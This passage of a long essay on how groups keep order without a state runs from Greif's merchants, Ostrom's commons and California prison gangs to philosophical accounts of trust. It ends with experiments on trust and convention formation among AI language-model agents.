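In 2012 the economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed most of this account. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows a closed coalition at work, that the merchants also did business with outsiders, and that they used courts to enforce their agreements with agents. Greif replied that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and he thought the courts played only a marginal part in that trade. Neither side denies that a merchant's reputation mattered. It remains unclear whether collective boycotts were the main way agreements were enforced. This is hard to settle from the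 merchants' letters, because if the threat of a boycott deterred cheating, there would have been few boycotts to write about.

Letters are less useful when traders don't know one another's names. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled a solution based on the judges at the medieval fairs of Champagne. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether his partner owes damages from an earlier case. If the partner then cheats him, the trader can complain to the judge only if he made that enquiry. The judge awards damages and records whether the cheat pays, and nobody trades with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

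Each step is in the interest of the trader who takes it. Suppose, again for illustration, that an honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a cheat gets 5 and his victim 0. An enquiry costs 0.2, a complaint costs 1, and damages are 4. The victim therefore gains 3 by complaining. The cheat can refuse to pay the damages, but he then gives up 2.8 in every later round (3 from an honest trade, less the enquiry), so he pays if his discount factor is above about 0.59. After paying, he keeps only 1 from the trade, so he would have done better to trade honestly. A trader who skips the enquiry to save 0.2 loses the right to complain, so his partner can cheat him without paying damages.

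The rule about enquiries is clever because it stops traders from leaving others to check records. But the model shows only that a judge without police could support trade. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the counts who ruled Champagne provided courts at the fairs and officials to enforce the judgments.

### Ranchers, herders and fishermen

Robert Ellickson, an American legal scholar, studied how neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto someone else's land. The law made the cattle's owner liable for the damage in some parts of the county but usually not in others. In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson reported that the neighbours took little notice of this difference. They expected owners throughout the county to fetch their animals and make up for any serious damage.

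The victim usually discovered the breach himself when he found a cow in his field. He would phone the owner and let a first offence go, partly because his own animals might stray later. If the owner did nothing, the victim complained about him to the neighbours. After that he might threaten to harm the animals, and occasionally somebody injured or killed one. People seldom went to a lawyer. Rutten adds that a bad neighbour also risked losing the cooperation of the rest of the community.

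Most of these penalties are easy to impose, and people may even enjoy the gossip. They work because neighbours also share fences and water and help one another in emergencies, so a man who gets a bad name over his cattle risks losing their cooperation in other matters. The system worked less well against a large rancher who didn't much care what people thought of him. In 1973 residents tired of one man's cattle persuaded the county to change the law for part of the range.

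Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied commons, which are resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people use and any of them can overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where villagers were not allowed to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A village official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it.

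The fishermen of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, paid nobody to watch over their fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for the spots, and each day everyone moved along one spot, so they all got a turn at the best ones. A man who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisherman whose turn it was. That fisherman had every reason to object, and the others supported him because they wanted their own turns protected.

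Ostrom compared commons that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to have:

1. The boundaries of the resource are clear, and so is who may use it.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of those whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the users are users themselves or answer to them.
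5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments don't challenge the users' right to organise themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each of which handles its own affairs.

A small first penalty makes sense where people break rules by mistake or in a bad year. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else sees that the rule is still in force. A heavy fine for a first offence might turn a useful neighbour into an enemy.

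In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of commons and found good support for most of these principles. Such evidence can't easily show whether good rules keep a commons in good condition, because people who already get on well may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after a pasture.

Ostrom also tested punishment in the laboratory, with James Walker and Roy Gardner. Groups that could fine one another but not talk lost most of what they gained to the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that could talk and choose their own system of fines did much better, and rarely had to use it. Their 1992 article, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, takes its title from Hobbes.

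### When a prison outgrows its code

Each of these arrangements relies on members knowing who did what. David Skarbek, a political economist, studied what happens when that knowledge is lost in California's prisons. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), he describes an informal convict code that required prisoners to pay their debts and not inform on others. When the prisons were small and many inmates had served time together before, prisoners knew who followed the code, and they shunned or attacked those who didn't.

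California's prison population grew from roughly 20,000 in the late 1970s to about 170,000 by 2006. Many of the new prisoners were young and knew nobody inside. A prisoner selling drugs on credit could no longer find out much about his buyer, and people in one prison might not hear about a man's bad reputation in another.

In Skarbek's account, gangs took over the job. The first had formed in 1957, and in time nearly every man in the state's prisons had to associate with some group, usually of his own race. Each group answers for its members. If a man doesn't pay his debt, his own group pays it, makes him work it off, or beats him to satisfy the creditor. A lender therefore needs to know the reputations of a few groups rather than thousands of individuals, and each group has a reason to vet new members.

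This solved the information problem but harmed the prisoners, because the groups enforce racial segregation and a man can be drawn into violence over somebody else's debt. It also brought back something close to Hobbes's ruler on a small scale, since gang leaders can compel their own members, although no gang rules all the others.

Skarbek's later book, *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020), compares other prisons. California's women's prisons hold far fewer people than its men's prisons and have no comparable gangs. Gangs also have much less control in England, where many men serve their sentences near home among people who know them or their families. Both cases fit his explanation, though women's and men's prisons differ in more than size.

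### One body to judge, many to punish

A growing group can leave punishment to its members and centralise only the decision about who did wrong, rather than hand punishment to gangs or a ruler. Hadfield and Weingast show what this requires in a model with a seller and two buyers. A council declares what counts as cheating, and the buyers punish cheating by boycotting the seller.

A joint boycott punishes faster than a lone one. Suppose the seller earns 2 a round from each buyer, can save 3.5 by cheating one of them, and has a discount factor of 0.9. (The numbers are mine to illustrate the point, not theirs.)

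If only the victim stays away for the next two rounds, the seller loses 3.42, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers stay away for one round, he loses 3.6, which makes cheating unprofitable.

The second buyer has to give up a round of trade to punish a wrong done to someone else. If honest deliveries are worth 1 a round to him and his discount factor is also 0.9, he loses 1 now by joining the punishment but maintains the threat that protects later deliveries worth 9.

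He will join only if he expects the council to protect him as well. He would gain nothing from a council that upheld only the first buyer's kind of complaint. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the council's rules have to be general, impersonal, and stable enough that he can learn something about later rulings from today's. The council must also be open to new kinds of complaint, because buyers' needs differ. Philosophers usually praise these qualities of law as limits on a ruler's power, but in this model the council needs them because it has no power and depends on volunteers.

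The model is weaker for large groups. The second buyer joins because a boycott fails without him. In a market with a thousand buyers, one absence would hardly affect the seller, so each buyer could stay out and hope that nobody minded. If one absence were enough to destroy everyone's confidence, the arrangement would end as soon as one buyer fell ill. Large groups probably need something extra, such as the Maghribi merchants' private reason for avoiding a cheat.

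Zdybel, in *Spontaneous norms in law and economics*, classifies rules by how they arise, who interprets them and who enforces them. Manners, for instance, grow out of practice, and no tribunal decides whether somebody was rude. Hobbes gives the sovereign the power to make, interpret and enforce rules. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* he argues that the power to judge would be useless to a sovereign who gave up command of the army, because nobody would carry out the laws. Hadfield and Weingast's council is a counterexample, at least in theory. It judges without an army, and the buyers carry out its rulings because each expects the other to.

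Dividing the powers has an advantage that Hobbes overlooked. If the council starts to favour its friends, the buyers can stop following it, whereas subjects can't so easily ignore a biased sovereign. But a boycott works only against somebody who needs to trade, so it can't stop a robber who takes the goods by force.

### What the cases share, and where the state was

| | Who noticed a breach | Who punished | What the offender could lose | Public authority nearby |
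|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | The merchant and those he wrote to | Merchants looking for an agent | Future work | Courts, of disputed importance |
| Champagne fairs, as modelled | The victim, who told a judge | Later trading partners | Future trade | The counts' courts and officials |
| Shasta County | The neighbour whose land the cattle entered | That neighbour, then others | Help, good name, livestock | County officials and courts |
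| Alanya | The fisherman whose turn it was | The other fishermen | Their support for his own turns | The mayor and local police, who kept a copy of the list |
| California prisons | The creditor or victim | The offender's own group | Protection from other groups | Guards |

All of these groups had some way of telling who belonged. Without one, someone who is excluded for cheating can return under a new name. Information about breaches was also easy to get, usually because the person who noticed a breach was the one it hurt. In most of the cases, people punished by withholding something they were free to withhold, so they had less to lose than a student who paid tokens to punish a stranger.

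Penalties generally let the offender regain good standing. Neighbours in Shasta County began with a phone call, and Abun ben Zedaka could trade again once he had paid. A group that expels people for good at the first offence loses members it could have kept, and an expelled member has no further reason to behave. Prisoners can't expel anybody, which may be one reason their penalties are so often violent.

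These features disadvantage outsiders. A merchant community that hires only its own members turns away honest agents born elsewhere. The cases are a biased sample, since groups that failed to keep order are less likely to have left letters or attracted researchers.

Hobbes's defenders can point to the last column of the table. If all these groups had a public authority nearby, the boycotts may have worked only because the authority kept people from answering them with violence. Rutten discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Macey's view that norms and the state work best together, with the state enforcing norms that a large society can't enforce on its own. Herrmann and colleagues found some support for this. Students punished cooperators more harshly in countries where the rule of law was weak, and also in countries where people were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. The researchers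 suggest that people may avoid revenge where they trust the courts. The evidence is only a correlation among 16 groups of students, and countries with weak courts differ from the others in many other ways.

The objection doesn't cover every case. Rutten describes the leopard-skin chief, who settled disputes over cattle in parts of East Africa. He was an ordinary man with no power to enforce his decisions, yet people accepted them, partly out of respect and partly because others would punish them if they didn't. So a group can sometimes settle even dangerous quarrels without a state. In the better-documented cases, though, members mostly punished one another for bad debts, stray cattle and stolen turns, and seldom faced anyone ready to kill them, the danger that worried Hobbes most.

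## What does trust add to incentives?

A rancher in Shasta County who phones his neighbour about a stray cow may trust him to fetch it, or may just know how much help the neighbour would lose by leaving it there. Some theorists think "trust" is only a name for this confidence in other people's incentives. Others think it is a separate attitude that lets people cooperate when cheating would go unpunished.

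### Three accounts of trust

The Italian social scientist Diego Gambetta gave a simple account of trust in 1988. As *The practice of trust* quotes him, we trust someone when we think the chance that he will help us, or at least not harm us, is high enough to consider cooperating with him. On this account, Hobbes's diffidence is a low estimate of that chance.

In Russell Hardin's definition, Ann trusts Ben because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reason to take her interests seriously. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest and presents it as one of the most common grounds for trust. The definition is from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

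The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. People who trust someone accept that he could harm them but don't expect him to. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, but this didn't depend on his good will towards them. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier adds that trusting people usually means giving them some discretion over something you care about, within limits they are supposed to understand. For example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even if he meant well.

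The accounts give different answers about an enemy soldier who keeps a local truce, a cashier who works under a camera, and a friend who has promised to feed the cat:

| | Estimate (Gambetta) | Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Good will (Baier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enemy** | Trust, if he is reliable enough | Trust if he wants the truce to last, but not if he only fears his officers | Mere reliance, unless he has some good will |
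| **Cashier** | Trust, which the camera increases | Trust if she wants to keep working there, but not if she only fears the police | Reliance on her fear, with trust only where the camera doesn't reach |
| **Friend** | Trust, but less if he is forgetful | Trust if he values the future of the friendship | Trust, which he can betray |

None of these accounts gets all three cases quite right. If the enemy keeps the truce 99 days in 100 and the friend remembers the cat on only 80, Gambetta's account implies that we trust the enemy more. That is sensible advice about whom to rely on, but it doesn't explain why only the friend could betray us. Hardin's definition fits poorly with a friend who is about to emigrate for good. He no longer has a shared future to protect, yet he would probably still feed the cat. And Baier herself says we trust enemies not to shoot when we raise a white flag, although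 a soldier who holds his fire only because he fears his officers shows no good will.

### The trust game

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) tested whether people trust when no incentive protects them. Two strangers in separate rooms get $10 each. The sender can pass any part of hers to the receiver, and the experimenters triple whatever she passes. The receiver then decides how much of the tripled sum to return.

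If the sender sends *x* and the receiver returns a fraction *r* of the tripled sum, she ends up with 10 − *x* + 3*rx*. She breaks even if he returns a third and gains only if he returns more. They play once, and not even the experimenters can tell who made which choice, so he has no reputation to protect and no punishment to fear. If he is selfish, he will keep everything, and a sender who foresees this will send nothing.

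Thirty of the 32 senders sent money. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment, senders passed $5.16 on average. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned more than the partner had sent, and 12 returned $1 or nothing. On average, senders got back about 30 per cent of the tripled sum and lost 50 cents.

Berg and colleagues then showed 28 new pairs what the first group had done. These senders passed only slightly more, $5.36, but they made an average profit of $1.10 because the receivers returned more, though the evidence for the increase in returns was weak. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, ran five sessions in which each new group saw the previous group's results. They tested whether behaviour would become more uniform from one session to the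 next, and found weaker and more mixed signs of this than in the original data.

The finding that people are willing to send money has replicated well. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 versions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants, who sent half of their money on average. In *The determinants of trust* (2024), which used large representative samples from six rich countries, people sent 6 units out of 10, and receivers returned 34 per cent of what they had available.

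Senders may have motives other than trust. Some are simply generous. In 2004 the economist James Cox let some senders give money to receivers who could not return any, and they still gave, though less than in the ordinary game. (According to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in a database of replications, a 2026 repeat of his study confirmed one of his findings but not another.)

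Other senders may just enjoy a gamble. To test this, Houser and colleagues (2010) compared people who sent money to a person with people who sent it to a computer. Those more willing to take risks sent more to the computer, but willingness to take risks did not predict how much people sent to another person. So senders don't seem to treat trusting a stranger as just another gamble, which counts against the view that trust is only an estimate of the odds.

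Gambetta's account fits the evidence better when partners meet repeatedly. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (2026), a meta-analysis of 68 studies, found that trust depended far more on how often the partner had repaid than on any other factor.

### Does trust explain cooperation?

Robbins (2016) claims that trust makes social order possible and that conflict is likely without it. A sceptic can reply that if Ann expects Ben to cooperate only because he would lose by cheating, her trust adds nothing beyond Ben's incentives. The philosopher Lawrence Becker raised an objection of this kind. According to *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, he thought that trust in Hardin's sense was no different from knowledge and power, though the essay finds this too simple.

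The assurance game suggests that trust adds at least something to incentives. Two groups can face exactly the same payoffs, yet one can be at peace and the other at war because their members expect different behaviour from one another. Gambetta would call those expectations trust. The case for trust is weaker in a single prisoner's dilemma, where it helps only among people who would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

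There is some evidence that trust helps people cooperate. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) combined 212 results and found that trust predicts cooperation more strongly when people's interests conflict more. This would be strange if trust were only confidence in incentives, because incentives favour defection in those situations. But the results are correlations, and people who intend to cooperate may assume that others do too.

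Toshio and Midori Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, call the two kinds of confidence assurance and trust. Assurance is the belief that a partner's incentives will make him cooperate. Trust is a tendency to think well of people when one doesn't know enough about them. (The assurance game takes its name from a broader meaning, confidence in the other party for any reason.) The Maghribi merchants, as Greif describes them, had assurance about agents from their own community, but relying on it kept them from hiring honest outsiders.

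Suppose a trader earns 3 from a partner she is sure of. A stranger would bring her 5 if he is honest and nothing if he isn't, so she should try him if she thinks more than 60 per cent of strangers are honest. If 70 per cent are, dealing with strangers would earn her 3.5 on average. But if she thinks only 50 per cent are, she will stay with her old partner and never discover her mistake. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe found the pattern this would predict in the experiments they report in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*. People formed committed relationships more often when they were less certain about others, and those with little general trust did so more than those with a lot.

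In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argue that most cooperation in large societies happens without trust. People can know only a small fraction of those they deal with well enough to trust them in Hardin's sense. Contracts, professional bodies, reputations and courts make strangers reliable instead, and people can often do well by distrusting those in power and keeping them in check. Even in small groups, it is hard to tell what trust contributes. Hardin (2004) points out that in a close community, moral commitment and fear of sanctions both push people to cooperate, so they might behave the same way if either were missing.

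Baier thinks that even coercion needs trust, because anyone who relies on an overseer with a whip has to trust him to do his part. This resembles the problem of who makes the sovereign's soldiers obey. But a guard who obeys because he expects the other guards to obey trusts them only in Gambetta's sense, since he needn't think that any of them wishes him well. So Cook, Hardin and Levi seem right that a society can run much of its business without good will, though people still need expectations about how others will behave.

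### Where penalties don't reach

Someone has to cooperate first, often before the other party has anything to lose by cheating. The threat of ending a relationship deters a partner only if he values the relationship, and two strangers don't yet have one. A sovereign or a record of past conduct can make the first move safer. Without either, whoever moves first has to risk being cheated, as the senders in the trust game did.

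Penalties also require somebody to notice the breach. Heavier fines can make up for some missed offences, but no fine will work if the sovereign never catches anybody. Baier argues that we can't avoid this risk, because the people who look after our health, our children or our reputation are necessarily in a position to harm them. We also can't write down in advance everything a good babysitter should do, so parents who trust one rely on him to use his judgement well when they aren't there to see it.

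Trust can also help a relationship survive an honest mistake. Suppose that an honest partner fails by accident one time in 20, while a cheat fails half the time. If Ann was 90 per cent sure that Ben was honest, one failure lowers that to about 47 per cent, and she may well stop dealing with him. If she was 99 per cent sure, it falls only to 91 per cent, and she can treat the failure as an accident. A second failure lowers it to about 50 per cent. So a well-trusted partner can be forgiven an accident that would have ended a newer relationship, but not an unlimited number of them. A player who follows permanent retaliation would have stopped cooperating after the first failure.

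Cheats can exploit this tolerance by claiming that their failures were accidents too. Baier warns that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust just as fellowship does. Trust also doesn't simply replace punishment. In a review of 83 studies from 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that the chance to punish raised cooperation more in societies where people trusted one another more. They suggest that people in high-trust societies may count on one another both to contribute and to punish those who don't. That could partly explain why punishment worked so much better in Boston than in Athens.

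### Trust between AI agents

According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier thought that trust could decline into constantly checking and testing the other person. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this idea to measure trust. When an agent has to pay to check a partner's work, checking less counts as trusting more.

Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one simple arithmetic puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. Every agent starts with four coins. In each round it can pass, spend a coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees the survivors, who keep their remaining coins. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, a random agent dies.

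Three of the agents run on the model being tested. The fourth, D, follows a script that fixes when it gives wrong answers. No one tells the others when D is wrong, but they can infer it when endorsements conflict or a volunteer dies. Some models check more than others whatever their partners do, so Chen tested six models and compared each with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

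| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked somewhat less, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant.

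Most of the capable models trusted D less after it failed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's checks per game rose from 1.33 to 2.51, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. When D failed only in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro never came to trust it, while Sonnet ended up checking as little as it would have without the failure.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D failed once early on, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 7 per cent without memory. Opus and Sonnet aimed only about a quarter of their checks at D, so they also checked teammates who had made no mistakes.

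Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and the timing of failures mattered more than their number. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D. When the same two failures came four games apart, it aimed only 24 per cent at D, even though the second failure was more recent. An agent that only counted failures would not show this difference. Chen suggests that the agents carry a compressed story from game to game, and that two adjacent failures fit the story "D is unreliable" better than two scattered ones.

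A good record softened the effect of later mistakes for Opus but not for GPT-5.1. By the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a D that had failed after three good games than of one that had failed at the start (39 per cent of its checks against 55). GPT-5.1 was more suspicious of the D that had failed later (92 per cent against 82).

GPT-5.1 had the best score in every scenario, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst. When D sometimes failed, 99 per cent of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. These results partly reflect the rules, which penalize checking and kill agents for delay. Suspicion might have helped if D had been trying to get the others killed. The samples were small, with five runs of each model when D was reliable and ten for each pattern of failure.

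Chen's measure fits Gambetta's account best. In a simplified version of the game, suppose an agent with four coins is about to volunteer and doubts only D's answer. If it checks, it escapes with three coins. If it doesn't check, it keeps all four if D is right and ends with none if D is wrong. Checking is therefore worth a coin only if the chance of an error is above a quarter. An agent that stops checking D behaves as if its estimate of that chance has fallen far enough to make checking not worthwhile. Chen makes no claim about what the agent believes or feels.

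The experiment can't show whether the agents trust D in Hardin's sense, because Chen changed D's record but never its incentives. An experimenter could keep D's record the same and tell the agents that D would gain if they died. If the agents then started checking more, that would show that their trust depends partly on what they think D has reason to do.

Testing Baier's account would require a different comparison, between an error that looked accidental and an identical one that looked deliberate. Even then, an AI agent may not have any good will to rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes trust between people as the main case and notes that AI may be only person-like. People seem to make a similar distinction, since they send less money when their partner is simulated (Johnson and Mislin).

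## Do AI agents form conventions without being told to?

Conventions don't depend on good will. Drivers keep left because they expect others to, whatever they think of one another. AI agents could therefore have conventions even if they lack the good will that Baier's kind of trust relies on. Researchers have tested whether they form conventions by giving groups of language models a choice between equally good options, with no leader to decide for them. The groups often agree, but it is less clear why, or whether their agreement is what Hume and Lewis meant by a convention.

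### The naming game

Most of these experiments use the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played it with groups of 24 AI agents. (The journal *Science Advances* published the paper in 2025.) The game repeats four steps:

1. The computer picks two agents at random.
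2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The computer adds the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five meetings.

The agent's memory is text in its next prompt that lists what both players chose and the points the agent won or lost. The prompt describes a two-player game, and the agent has to say what Player 1 should pick. The prompt doesn't mention the other 22 agents, and no agent gets points for group-wide agreement.

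If the first choices are random, two agents match about one time in ten. Several letters then stay popular for a while, until every agent uses the same one. This happened with all four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but Llama 2 reached agreement by the fifteenth population round. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, that is about 30 meetings per agent. Groups of 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds.

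These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them with newer ones. The later experiments also mostly used models well behind the best of 2026, so the exact numbers may not hold for current agents.

### A preference that no single agent has

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable and each should win about equally often. Part of this bias came from individual agents. When A was among the options, agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start, and the groups always settled on it. But groups also favoured particular letters when their members showed no preference individually.

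In one test, agents could choose only Q or M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By its third meeting it chose M 56 per cent of the time, because it responded differently to histories that mirrored each other. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. After the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this gave M an early lead, and agents that kept meeting M then chose it more often.

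*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses records of how four models respond to every possible memory to simulate much larger groups. Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents had, create a new one, or reverse it. Llama 3.1 agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Testing one agent therefore doesn't reveal which convention a group will adopt. Larger groups were also more predictable, because a few lucky matches at the start mattered less. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that agreed chose the same word.

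Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the rival letter. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that this takes about a quarter of the group. With AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2. The comparison is rough because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and a different time limit. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an agreed letter without any committed agents. In the models of Young and others, chance mistakes can move a population to its risk-dominant equilibrium. In this experiment both letters earned the same reward, so the bias towards one of them came from the language model.

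### Do the models already know the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that anything emerged in these groups. They argue that language models were probably trained on research about such games, so they may recognise the set-up and reproduce the known result. They gave 14 models the game's description ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would end in general agreement.

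They also object to a rule in the simulation's code that cuts an agent's list of words down to the last one that produced a match. This makes further matches on that word more likely, so they consider it trivial that agents keep using it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that this could explain agreement within a pair but not across a group, which is what Barrie and Törnberg want to explain. Different pairs first match on different letters, so if each agent rigidly repeated its successful choice, the group would stay divided. They also asked the models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time, so the models' advice to repeat a successful choice is advice for a pair.

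A more flexible habit, in which agents repeat their letter after a match and change it after a mismatch, wouldn't produce agreement either. If there are only two letters, Q and M, a Q agent and an M agent that meet will each change to the other's letter, so the number of agents using each letter never changes. (This illustration isn't from either paper.) After their first meeting, the Llama 3.1 agents followed this habit more than 97 per cent of the time. Their agreement must therefore come from how they respond to longer histories.

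The reply's best evidence is that conventions could be overturned by a few committed agents, or collapse without any. Neither would happen if the models were acting out a remembered story in which the group agrees and then sticks to its choice, so this seems to me to defeat the claim that they are. They may still have learned from human writing a general policy of choosing what their partners have been choosing. But people learn such policies too, and someone who learns from a handbook to keep left is still following a convention. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

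An experimenter could separate the two readings by keeping the instructions the same and changing something that the agents can't see but that should affect the outcome. Agents that are reciting an ending should reach it despite the change. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, or looking inside the model for signs that it recognises the game. But a model might recognise the game without using that knowledge. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favour a stricter standard for claims of emergence: researchers must find an internal mechanism and show that altering it changes behaviour. Here, they would suppress the model's recognition of the game and see whether the agents still agree.

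### Who meets whom

Two experiments from 2026 changed almost nothing except conditions the agents couldn't see. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each could meet only three neighbours. The instructions didn't mention the network. In some networks, any two agents were a few steps apart, while others consisted of tight clusters with few links between them. More competing letters stayed in use in the clustered networks, and agents that linked two clusters matched their partners less often than others did.

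When agents remembered ten meetings instead of two, the well-mixed networks took longer to settle. The clustered networks settled faster, but their agents kept using several letters instead of agreeing on one.

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), Saab and Abdallah had groups of ten agents choose among made-up labels. Without a record of past meetings, none of 45 groups ended in agreement, although the agents had the same instructions. With a record of three or ten meetings, every group agreed at least briefly, which suggests that the models were not simply reciting a memorized outcome. The mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept its agreement to the end in only 6 of 18 runs, whereas a smaller and a larger version of the same model kept theirs in all 18.

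Saab and Abdallah then mixed four models in one group and paired agents whose preferences were already similar. With this pairing, 21 of 126 runs with memory ended in agreement. The number rose to 31 when the same agents had the same number of meetings but with random partners, and to 78 when the meetings were also spread across the whole group so that no agent was left out for long. Some mixed groups stayed divided even when different models met often, although each model could reach agreement in a group made up only of that model. This matters for agents with different owners, which may run on different models.

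### A thousand agents with nothing to gain

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on a much larger experiment. The primary paper is *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *Science Advances*. Their 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describes the method in detail.

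Half of the agents start with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. The computer picks an agent at random, shows it what every other agent currently supports, and asks which option it will support. The agent has no memory, no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing.

Let *m* be the first option's share of the group minus the second's, so that a 60–40 split gives 0.2. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picks the first option is close to

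P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At 0, an agent picks at random. At 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which roughly reproduces the split. At 3, it does so 77 per cent of the time, so the majority grows.

Complete agreement also requires a force strong enough to overcome random lapses. The threshold is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the force also weakens as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest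 group they tested. The evidence at that scale is thin, since they timed only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

The same formula describes how atoms line up in a magnet, which is a good reason not to read much social understanding into it.

### Convention or imitation?

De Marzo told PsyPost, in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the agents agree "simply by following whatever the majority around them holds". That sounds like imitation, and by Lewis's definition it isn't a convention. People who follow a convention prefer to match one another and want others to match too, but these agents had no stake in matching. Their agreement is more like contagious yawning, which spreads even though nobody wants the others to yawn.

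The computer kept randomly swapping the names of the two options to cancel out any preference for a particular letter, so the agents had no fixed word to agree on. An agent might see most of the group supporting "k" on one turn and the same agents supporting "z" on the next. It could follow the majority each turn, but it couldn't learn what to expect on the next one.

The naming game is closer to Lewis's definition, because each agent scores more when it matches its partner, and another letter would have worked just as well. But Lewis also requires people to expect almost everyone in the population to conform, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say in their reply to Barrie and Törnberg that their agents assume they are playing against a single partner. This helps to rebut the charge of recitation, but it also makes it harder to call the result a convention in Lewis's sense. The result fits better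 with Skyrms's view that conventions can evolve among individuals who know very little about their population.

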